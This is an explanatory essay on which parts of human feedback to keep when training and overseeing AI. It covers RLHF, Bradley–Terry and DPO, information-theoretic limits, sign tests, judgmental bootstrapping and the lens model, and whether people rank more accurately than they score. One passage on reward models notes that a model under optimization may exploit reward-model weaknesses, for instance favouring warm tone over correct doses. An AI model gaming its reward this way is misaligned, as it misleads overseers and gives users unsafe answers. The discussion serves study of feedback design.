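# Keeping only the reliable part of human feedback when training and overseeing AI

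## What a human judgment contains and what is lost by keeping part of it

Human feedback, in the training of AI systems, consists of people's judgments about what a system has produced or is about to do. Developers use these judgments to train systems, correct them and sometimes stop them. The person giving the judgment is the overseer. A single judgment usually contains several pieces of information, and most designs use only some of them. For example, a training method may keep which of two answers the overseer preferred but drop how strongly, and a robot's controller may keep the moment at which someone interrupted it but drop what that person did next. The information that a design passes on to the learner is the kept part, and the rest is the discarded part. Designers discard information mostly because they distrust it or find it expensive to collect. The discarded part is often little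 more than error, but it can also be the only record of something the system needed to learn.

A reviewer reads two answers about how much paracetamol a healthy adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives a limit of 4 grams. Answer B is warmer and easier to read, but gives a limit of 6 grams. The reviewer scores A at 7 out of 10 and B at 5, marks A as better, flags an error in B and corrects its limit to 4 grams. This judgment contains a ranking of the two answers, the size of the gap between them, an error flag and a correction.

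### How each part can go wrong

The order is ordinal feedback. It records that A is better than B, but not preference strength, which is how much better the overseer thinks A is. People get the order wrong when two answers are close, and they also have to weigh one quality against another. A reviewer who did not know the dose might honestly put B first for its warmth, and nobody could tell from the order alone which quality had decided it.

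The scores are cardinal feedback, which means that the size of the gap between them is meaningful, here 2 points between 7 and 5. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, describes ratings as noisier and more subjective than rankings. Reviewers use scales inconsistently, favour the middle, and score an answer differently depending on what they read before it. They also differ from one another in how they use the scale, which is called miscalibration, so one may give a 7 where another gives a 4. The gap of 2 may also be misleading, because B's advice could damage a reader's liver, yet the reviewer weighed that danger against B's pleasant tone and gave it a 5.

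The flag is a yes-or-no mark on a single output. A reviewer can miss an error or flag a correct statement, and the flag doesn't distinguish a misspelling from an overdose. The correction is the only part that supplies the right answer, provided the reviewer knows it. A reviewer can correctly flag a dose of 6 grams and then write 3 grams, which is wrong too. Corrections also take the longest to produce, and a learner has to interpret the free text before it can use it.

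Two kinds of error run through all of this. Noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next and averages out. Bias is error that leans the same way each time and does not. Write a score as

s = q + b + e,

where q is the answer's true quality, b the bias and e the noise, with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent scores still contains all of b, while the standard deviation of its noise shrinks to σ/√n. If σ is one point, a hundred reviewers bring the noise down to a tenth of a point. If they all add half a point for a friendly tone, B's average stays half a point too high however many of them there are. A linear model fitted to one judge's past scores has the same limitation, since it strips out the judge's inconsistency and reproduces the bias. Which kind of error one is facing can depend on who does the judging. A single reviewer's harshness is a bias in everything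 that reviewer scores, but it acts as noise when developers assign answers at random to a large pool of reviewers, some harsh and some lenient.

### From judgments to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on such signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as three steps. The model first learns to imitate human-written answers. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The paracetamol correction could be used in the imitation step and the order is used in the comparison step, but the pipeline doesn't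 use the 7, the 5 or the flag.

To get from orders to rewards, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that one could work them out given unlimited data of this kind; adding ten to the reward of every answer leaves all the probabilities as they were. The formula also brings size back in by a side door. No reviewer tells the learner how much better A is, but if 88% of reviewers choose A, the learner infers a difference of 2. It is reading preference strength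 off the rate of disagreement, and that reading is only as good as the assumed curve. Without some such assumption, orders alone do not fix the sizes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the language model π that maximizes the RLHF objective with its penalty, the reward r(x, y) equals τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt x, where y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model and τ is the weight of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, so the log-ratios can replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training the language model to make the recorded choices probable under this formula raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The data are still a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In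 *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert reports that almost everyone in practice trains on comparisons reduced to this form and keeps any ratings separately.

### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory sets a limit on what such reductions can achieve. It needs a measure of information, and the usual one starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has observed it. If X takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

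H(X) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

The entropy H(X) is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine X. A flag that reviewers raise on half of all answers has an entropy of 1 bit, while one they raise on a tenth of answers has only 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict. A ten-point score has 3.3 bits if reviewers use all ten points equally often. Entropy is only an upper limit on how much a judgment reveals about quality, since some of those 3.3 bits reflect the reviewer's mood. The amount that a judgment Y reveals about the true quality Q is their mutual information, I(Q;Y) = H(Q) − H(Q|Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about Q.

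Now let g(Y) be the kept part, any function of the full judgment. The data-processing inequality, as Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on information theory, sets it out, is

I(Q;Y) ≥ I(Q;g(Y)).

For an ideal learner that knows how the person errs, a function of the judgment never carries more information than the judgment. The proof is short. Write Z for g(Y) and expand the information that Y and Z jointly carry about Q in two ways:

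I(Q;Z) + I(Q;Y|Z) = I(Q;Y) + I(Q;Z|Y).

The last term is zero because Z adds no information about Q once Y is known. The loss from discarding part of the judgment is therefore I(Q;Y|Z), the information about Q that the full judgment Y adds to the kept part Z. This loss can be zero but not negative.

The kept part is sufficient when discarding the rest loses no information. Suppose ten reviewers independently give answer A a thumbs up or a thumbs down, each with the same unknown probability p of approving. The number of thumbs up then contains all the information the ten votes provide about p, so a developer can delete the record of who voted which way without losing any of it. If two of the ten are pharmacists and the rest are guessing, the count is no longer sufficient, because it doesn't show how the pharmacists voted.

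The size of the loss depends on what the learner has to predict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an estimate for HelpSteer3, an open dataset in which several annotators compare each pair of answers, score the preference and write comments. A single annotator's bare preference held most of the information needed to predict which answer the majority chose, and scores and comments added only a modest amount. But this test favours the bare preference, because the majority choice is also a preference and includes the annotator's own vote. When the target was instead how strongly an annotator preferred one answer, the comments added about 0.9 bits beyond the direction of the preference, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled them among annotators. The comments are therefore nearly redundant for a learner that only has to rank answers, but a learner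 that has to recognise when the difference is serious would lose useful information without them.

### Why discarding can still pay

The theorem assumes that the learner knows how people err, that a person's judgment doesn't depend on which parts of it the design keeps, and that no one optimizes against the learner's conclusions. Each assumption can fail in practice, and each failure gives designers a reason to discard part of the judgment.

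A real learner that keeps the scores may get the ranking wrong. Suppose one reviewer gives answer A a 7 and answer B a 5, while a harsher reviewer scores everything three points lower, giving A a 4 and B a 2. If the harsher reviewer scores only A and the original reviewer scores only B, the file shows 4 for A and 5 for B, and a learner that compares raw numbers concludes that B is better. Both reviewers would have put A first if each had compared both answers. An ideal learner would know about the three-point difference and correct for it, so it would lose nothing by keeping the scores. Discarding the scores protects a learner that doesn't know about the difference, but it also removes any true information they held about how much better one answer is than the other.

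People may also answer a narrower question more accurately or more cheaply. Lambert observes that humans can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one, and Liu and colleagues give the same reason for collecting comparisons instead of example answers written by people. A reviewer may recognise that 6 grams is too much without being able to state the limit. The inequality does not apply here, because the answer to a different question is a new judgment, not a function of the old one.

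The remaining reason for discarding part of a judgment is that training can amplify its errors. A language model under optimization drifts towards whatever raises its predicted reward, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without becoming any better aligned. An extra half point for warmth distorts a table of scores only slightly, but once a model trains against those scores, warmth becomes an easier way to raise the reward than getting doses right. A reward that depended only on whether a reviewer had found a factual error would be harder to raise through warmth. But this supports dropping only the parts of a judgment that carry the bias. Reviewers who overscore warm answers will also tend to prefer them, so a design that keeps the ranking of answers and drops the size of the differences between them can pass the same bias on.

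### Discarding after collection and asking for less

Designers can end up with only part of a judgment by collecting a detailed one and discarding some of it, or by collecting only part in the first place. They do not always distinguish the two. Lambert describes both. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from A much better to B much better, and developers usually reduce graded preferences like these to chosen and rejected before training. In the research demonstrations of Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, users only click thumbs up or thumbs down.

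Reducing a mark on an eight-point scale to a choice between two responses discards information after it has been collected. The inequality applies in full, since the choice is a function of the mark, and the developer has already paid for the reviewer's time. But the loss is reversible if the developer keeps the marks, because a later team can use them to test whether strong preferences deserve more weight than weak ones. Offering reviewers only two buttons collects less information in the first place. This saves effort and money, which matters because Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, but the strength of each preference is never recorded and can't be recovered later.

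Asking reviewers for less can also change the answers they still give. An eight-point scale with no midpoint forces a reviewer to lean one way, while a five-point scale allows "about the same", so the same people would make different sets of choices on the two scales. Similarly, a reviewer who has to correct the paracetamol dose will probably look it up, and may then choose A for a better reason than style. Asking for the correction would keep that benefit even if the developer then threw the correction away.

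### What the sign of a measurement is worth

In one simple case, we can calculate exactly how much is lost by discarding part of a judgment. Suppose many reviewers each score answers A and B and report the difference, X = θ + noise, where θ is the true gap between the answers and is small compared with the noise. The learner has to determine whether θ is above zero. It can either average the reported differences or keep only their signs, which preserves each reviewer's ordering of the answers, and count the pluses.

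Duchi (2021), in *Asymptotic testing*, compares the two procedures by how far each statistic moves when θ moves, relative to its own spread. A single difference has mean θ and standard deviation σ, which gives a ratio of θ/σ. A single sign, coded as +1 or −1, has a mean of about 2f(0)θ, where f(0) is the height of the noise curve at its centre, and a standard deviation close to 1. The number of reviewers needed for a given level of confidence falls with the square of the ratio. So the efficiency of the sign relative to the average is

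(2 f(0) σ)².

For normal noise (the bell curve), f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)) and the efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so the learner needs 157 reviewers who give only an order to match 100 whose differences it averages. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails, which means most reviewers are nearly right and a few are far off. Its density is ½e^(−|x|), so f(0) = ½, σ = √2, and the efficiency is 2. In this case, the learner needs only 50 reviewers who give an order to match 100 whose differences it averages.

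The sign test beats the average under Laplace noise, even though it uses less of the data, because the average gives the most extreme reviewers the most influence. A better estimate of θ is the value that makes the reported differences most probable. Under Laplace noise, that value minimizes Σ|Xᵢ − θ|, so it is the median. With n reviewers, the median has a variance of about 1/n, compared with 2/n for the average, and no estimator improves on it when n is large. The sign test is as efficient as the median. Near θ = 0, the log-likelihood of Laplace data changes with θ at a rate equal to the sum of the signs, so for small effects the sizes add almost no information. Under normal noise, the corresponding sum is of the differences themselves, so discarding their sizes loses 36% of the information.

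Keeping only the sign therefore helps only when the learner would use the wrong estimator on the sizes, since a learner that knew the shape of the noise would never do worse for having them. Whether real reviewers' errors are closer to the normal case or the Laplace case has to be measured, and a ten-point scale limits how extreme any rating can be. Neither method corrects a bias that reviewers share. If A is truly better by 0.3 points and every reviewer gives B an extra half point for warmth, both methods will settle on B, and adding reviewers will increase confidence in that wrong answer.

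*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) shows that the sign test's loss under normal noise applies to any scheme that keeps one bit per measurement, even one that adjusts each question based on earlier answers. When n is large, no such scheme can estimate θ with a variance below that of the median, 1/(4f(0)²n), for a class of symmetric noise distributions that includes the normal and the Laplace. With normal noise, the variance is again at least π/2 times what the full measurements would give.

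That figure holds only if the yes-or-no question tests a value close to the true one. Suppose the question is whether a measurement falls below a fixed threshold. With normal noise and a threshold two standard deviations from the true value, Kipnis and Duchi find that efficiency drops below 15%, since nearly everyone gives the same reply. Similarly, under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a reward difference of 4 yields about a fourteenth as much information about that difference as an evenly matched pair. In the one-bit case, the designer can use a small first batch of replies to estimate the true value roughly, then move the threshold there once. The remaining replies then reach the best efficiency that one bit allows.

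## Keeping a judge's rule and dropping the inconsistency

A reviewer who scores many similar answers tends to follow a rule, such as giving accuracy more weight than tone, but doesn't apply it the same way every time. With enough of those scores, a statistician can estimate the rule and use it in the reviewer's place. This keeps the pattern that runs through all the judgments and discards whatever made each one depart from it. Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping.

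Reward models replace people in much the same way, but most of the evidence on bootstrapping comes from older studies of clinicians, bankers and students. The researchers in those studies knew the right answers, so they could measure the gains and losses from replacing a person with a model of their judgment.

### From judgments to a rule

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, uses the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The method has four steps:

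1. Turn each interview into numbers, such as how often the caller has attempted suicide before and whether there is a weapon within reach. These numbers are the cues.
2. Collect the psychologist's risk ratings for many callers.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the ratings.
4. For each new caller, compute the weighted sum and use it as the rating.

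The method doesn't require knowing which callers went on to attempt suicide, so an overseer can use it without knowing the correct answers. Boredom, tiredness and distraction shift a clinician's ratings in ways unrelated to the caller. Goldberg expected the method to help because the regression averages over these shifts, though any bias stays in the rule.

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had filled in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores, and hospitals or clinics had diagnosed each one as psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient from least to most psychotic. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the rules fitted to their ratings by regression averaged 0.31. The rule was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of the 29 cases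 (later accounts often give 26). Most rules were also more accurate than their clinicians on patients not used in the fitting. This was true of 86% of the rules when they were fitted to half the patients and tested on the other half, and of 72% when they were fitted to only a tenth.

The improvements were small, though. No rule improved on its clinician by more than 0.07, whereas the clinicians' own accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. The least accurate clinician's rule reached only 0.16, so the choice of clinician mattered far more than whether the researchers modelled that clinician's judgments. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best clinician without the diagnoses. In particular, how closely a clinician's ratings followed a linear rule was unrelated to their accuracy.

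### Keeping only the signs of the weights

A rule fitted to a judge's decisions might do better than the judge because it captures the judge's expertise, or because almost any sensible weighted sum of the cues would do better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test that Dawes and Corrigan designed to separate these explanations. They put all the cues on a common scale and fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always raised the predicted grades. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five studies. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the truth, averaged over judges or random draws where there were several.

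| Prediction | Judge | Rule fitted to judge | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
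| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The fitted rule was more accurate than the judge in every study. But random weights did better than the fitted rule in three of the five, and equal weights did better in all of them, so the judges' opinions about how much each cue should count made the rule less accurate. Dawes concludes that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it", meaning that they know which facts matter and in which direction but combine them badly.

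In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the coded features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them using a regression on survival times.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Reversing a sign matters much more, because X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero. The value of the ellipses in the table came from multiplying pairs of features, which no weighted sum can reproduce exactly. Equal weights still reached 0.97 because increasing any feature always increased the ellipse's value.

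There is also a mathematical reason why equal weights must do better than the average set of random ones. Suppose M standardized scores have an average correlation r̄ with the truth and an average correlation c̄ with one another. The correlation of their sum with the truth is

M r̄ / √(M + M(M − 1)c̄),

which is at least r̄, because the denominator is never more than M. Four uncorrelated scores that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, for example, give a sum with a correlation of 0.6. Now treat each random-weight rule as one such score. Averaging thousands of them cancels the random differences between the weights and leaves the equal-weight rule, which must then do at least as well as the random rules do on average.

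Equal weights can predict better than weights estimated from real outcomes when data are scarce. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before it reliably predicts new cases better than equal weights. For the Oregon faculty ratings, regression weights reached a correlation of 0.38 on students they had not been fitted to, against 0.48 for equal weights. For the 861 psychiatric patients, regression did better, with 0.46 against 0.34. Good weights can therefore improve prediction, but the judges in these studies were a poor source of them.

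Weighting every factor equally can also settle a dispute between people who disagree only about the weights. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition, and opponents argued that the new bullets caused worse injuries. As Dawes recounts, Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each effect should count, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. This led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council adopted it.

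These results depend on the right signs. Dawes and Corrigan set the signs themselves instead of deriving them from the judges, so their test shows only that correct signs are enough. The claim that experts supply those signs comes from Dawes's wider argument. The method also lets strength in one cue make up for weakness in another. Suppose half of all answers about paracetamol give a wrong dose. On a standardized scale, right and wrong answers are then two standard deviations apart in accuracy. With equal weights, an answer recommending an overdose would therefore outscore a correct one whenever its tone was more than two standard deviations warmer.

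### The lens model equation

A linear rule discards the judge's lapses, but it also discards any knowledge that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. Psychologists separate the two with the lens model, which describes the judgment and the truth as two functions of the same cues. Its central equation is

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

The terms are all correlations:

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
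- R_e is the predictability of the truth, or how well the best linear rule for the cues predicts it.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, or how well the judge's own linear rule predicts the judgments.
- G is the match between the two rules, the correlation between their predictions.
- C is the correlation between what the two rules miss, and measures valid knowledge outside the linear rule.

The equation follows from scaling the judgments and the truth to a standard deviation of 1, then splitting each into a linear prediction from the cues and a residual. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues, so the judgments correlate with the truth only through the correlation between the two predictions and the correlation between the two residuals. The predicted judgments have a standard deviation of R_s, and their residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − R_s²).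 For the truth, R_e replaces R_s. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviations of the two parts it relates gives the equation's two terms.

Replacing the judge with the fitted rule sets R_s to 1 and removes the second term, which leaves an accuracy of G·R_e. The change in accuracy is therefore

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

The first part is the gain from perfect consistency, and the second is the loss from discarding what the linear rule missed. For the typical clinician in Goldberg's study, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Consistency therefore added about 0.07 to the correlation, but losing the knowledge the rule missed subtracted about 0.045, leaving a net gain of about 0.03.

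Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians for each patient, which gave a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A rule fitted to these averages had a slightly lower correlation, 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so R_s was 0.89 and the rule had little inconsistency left to remove. Averaging also raised C to 0.13, because the residuals contained less noise to obscure what the clinicians knew beyond the rule. A judge who knows something beyond the rule can therefore still have a low C because of noise. R_s is ambiguous too, since a judge who applied a complicated rule perfectly every time would still score below 1.

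### The break-even point

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, while the rules fitted to them averaged 0.64. The other averages were 0.81 for G, 0.80 for R_s, 0.79 for R_e and 0.05 for C. Putting these into the lens model equation gives about 0.53 instead of 0.55, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

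Replacing the judge stops paying when the benefit of consistency equals the cost of the lost knowledge. Solving for C gives

C* = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) / √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

At the average values this is 0.128/0.368, or about 0.35. The replacement would do harm only if a judge's residuals had a correlation above 0.35 with the residuals of the truth, and the observed average was 0.05.

That margin is less safe than it looks. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many laboratory papers that didn't report it, which was reasonable for artificial tasks but lowers the average. The break-even point also falls when the cues predict the truth poorly. With Goldberg's values, it is only 0.13 for a typical clinician and 0.09 for the averaged ratings, whose actual C is 0.13. G·R_e also estimates a rule's accuracy on the cases used to fit it, and as Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge, only new cases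 can really test a rule.

The gain shrinks when judges have experience, when they have to work out the cues for themselves, and when the cues overlap. The table shows the average gain that Karelaia and Hogarth found in each condition, with break-even values calculated from that condition's averages.

| Condition | Gain from using the rule | C | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
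| Experts | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Researchers supply the cues | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Judges infer the cues | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| No overlap between cues | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| High overlap between cues | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Experts come closest to the break-even point. More of their accuracy lay outside the linear rule than novices' did, though they were no more accurate than novices overall. When judges have to infer the cues, they may notice things that the researchers never recorded, and a rule built from the recorded cues can't use that information. Overlapping cues may also help a judge, because someone who relies on one cue in one case and a similar cue in the next can be inconsistent without losing much accuracy.

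A person overseeing an AI system is often like the expert who infers the cues. A code reviewer, for example, isn't given a list of eleven numbers, and may object to something about the code that no one thought to record. The average gain across all 259 environments is a poor guide to such cases.

### Valid knowledge in the residual

Dawes knew of only one published exception to the success of bootstrapping when he wrote. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the rules fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. 77% of the officers did better than their own rules. But several of the ratios had very skewed distributions, with a few firms far from the rest. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and fitted the rules again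 to the same judgments, and 72% of the new rules did better than their officers.

A poor choice of scale can therefore make a judge seem to know something beyond the rule. If an officer treats a fall in a ratio from 2 to 1 as seriously as a fall from 20 to 10, a linear rule using the raw ratio will miss the pattern, but one using its logarithm will capture it. This is a reason to improve the description of the cues before deciding whether the residual is worth keeping. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than even the rescaled rules.

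The clinicians in Goldberg's data knew something that rescaling single cues could not have captured. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reexamined the same 29 clinicians' judgments for patterns that the linear rules had missed. Some MMPI scales measure signs of psychosis. Suppose two patients have the same average score on two of these scales, but the first has two moderate scores and the second has one high score and one low score. The clinicians tended to rate the second patient as more likely to be psychotic. They were right, because under the diagnostic system of the time a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis.

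Ganzach measured this unevenness, which he calls scatter, separately for the psychotic and neurotic scales. Adding the two measures to the best known linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter in the psychotic scales also tended to have a higher C. Goldberg had earlier tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one was related to the linear formula's errors, about as many as chance would produce. The useful pattern was in the judgments themselves, and it could be found only because the researchers had kept the original ratings.

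The improvement in correlation was small, but this kind of rule matters a great deal in safety work. One dangerous instruction can make an otherwise excellent answer unacceptable, just as one strong symptom could settle a diagnosis. A reviewer who rejects such an answer outright is applying a rule that a weighted sum can't express, because the sum lets the answer's good qualities offset the danger. But not every nonlinear pattern in a person's judgments reflects knowledge. Ganzach also found a pattern in the clinicians' ratings that didn't appear in the diagnoses, and he could distinguish it from the valid patterns only because he had the diagnoses for comparison.

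### A later meta-analysis

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) reviewed 35 studies with 52 judgment tasks in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. They left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that people making real decisions rarely get either. The rules were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from summaries of an inkblot test. For pathologists rating the severity of Hodgkin's disease in 193 biopsies, the change was −0.01. This fits Einhorn's finding that such ratings had almost no validity, since making them consistent would not make them useful.

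The effect of experience is less clear than Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, the gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. They also analyzed 44 of the tasks separately, correcting for measurement error and similar distortions. There the gain was 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. The correction alone can't explain the reversal, because experts were already ahead in the second analysis before correction, by 0.13 to 0.02. The choice of tasks and the method of combining them must account for at least part of it.

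Experts and novices are also hard to compare because they usually do different work. Only one study in the review gave both groups the same tasks (four kinds of weather forecast), and its rules were no more accurate than the forecasters. It is therefore unsafe to assume that experienced overseers would lose too much from bootstrapping or that novices would gain the most.

### Bootstrapping where nobody has the outcomes

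The case most like overseeing a new AI system is when people must judge something unfamiliar and there are no outcomes to train on. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, imitated this situation by asking 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. They saw no past temperatures for those cities and got no feedback. Each person judged one American city, one foreign city in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half could consult a temperature curve for an American city of their choice.

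The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and replaced the estimates with values from the curve. The curve was a polynomial, not a straight line, but the method still kept the pattern in the estimates and discarded the departures from it. Smoothing reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people working alone and by 0.63 degrees for those who had a reference curve. The benefit was largest for southern cities and smaller for the other foreign cities, with no clear effect for American ones. Averaging each month's estimate with those for the neighbouring months worked about as well, so the result didn't depend on the particular curve.

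These gains are small compared with the average error of 16.1 degrees for people working alone. Smoothing removes a stray estimate for one month, but if someone believes January is cold in Sydney, the smoothed curve will show a cold January too. Consulting a reference curve reduced the average error much more, to 12.7 degrees, because it gave people information they didn't have. That benefit was greatest for American cities and smallest for southern ones, the opposite of the pattern for smoothing.

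### Correlation as a measure of success

Nearly all the older studies measure accuracy by correlation, which depends on how well the judgments track the truth across all cases. A constant error doesn't change it, so a judge who rates everything three points too low has the same correlation as one who gets the level right. Correlation also doesn't reflect that some mistakes do more harm than others. Dawes quotes two critics, Remus and Jenicke, who objected that it leaves out the harm of wrongly diagnosing a patient or rejecting a good student. He replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, so what matters is a good ranking, and that the critics had not specified any harms that would favour the judges.

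His reply works for admitting the best twenty applicants or choosing the better of two answers. It is weaker when an overseer must decide whether a single output is safe to release, because that decision depends on an absolute standard and one kind of error is much worse than the other. Karelaia and Hogarth concede that the lens model treats errors in both directions as equally bad, and that this may be wrong outside the laboratory. A rule fitted to a reviewer's judgments could rank a thousand answers more accurately than the reviewer and still approve the one answer the reviewer would have rejected because of a detail nobody had recorded as a cue.

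## Whether people rank more accurately than they score

How a reviewer uses the scale affects their scores but usually not their rankings. Suppose a reviewer gives the score f(x) to an answer of quality x. If f is increasing, better answers get higher scores, so the scores put the answers in the right order whatever the shape of f. Miscalibrated reviewers have different functions f, and they can differ in more than harshness. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives an example in which a moderate reviewer's 0.2 means the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1, but the moderate reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the extreme reviewer's 0.9, so adding a constant to one reviewer's scores would not line up the two scales.

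Developers can try to estimate each reviewer's scale and correct for it. This takes many scores per reviewer. If each reviewer scores only one answer, developers can't tell from the data whether a low score reflects a harsh reviewer or a bad answer. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012 and found that normalizing reviewers' scores generally did significant harm.

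Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person's rating standards also shift over time, for example as the robot they are rating improves. They let eight people choose how many rating classes to use for clips of simulated robots, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. In their theoretical paper *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assume that people rank reliably but struggle to assign numbers. They take this premise from psychology and don't test it.

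People use rating scales differently, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different people. But it doesn't show that a person's comparisons are more accurate than the same person's scores. Even an unusual scale preserves that person's order if they use it consistently, so any error in their scores beyond the error in their comparisons must come from noise or from drift in how they use the scale.

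### Experiments on seven tasks

If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, a developer might as well collect the scores and work out the order afterwards. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, randomly assigning some to enter a number for each item and the rest to pick the item with the larger value from each pair. They then converted each scorer's numbers into an order by comparing consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error. The table uses figures from a later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

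| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
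| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for these two tasks the error is how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in six of the seven tasks. Differences in how harshly workers score can't explain this, because the researchers only compared scores from the same worker. Their explanation is that people judge a pair directly, without scoring each item first, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply.

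Comparing had a large advantage for circles and piano notes, which people perceive directly. On the other tasks the difference was small, and scorers did slightly better at rating taglines, which is probably the task most like judging a language model's writing. Some of the figures changed a good deal between the two papers. In the 2014 paper, the scorers' error for city distances was 46%, not 20%, and comparing had the lower error on taglines, at 29% versus 31%.

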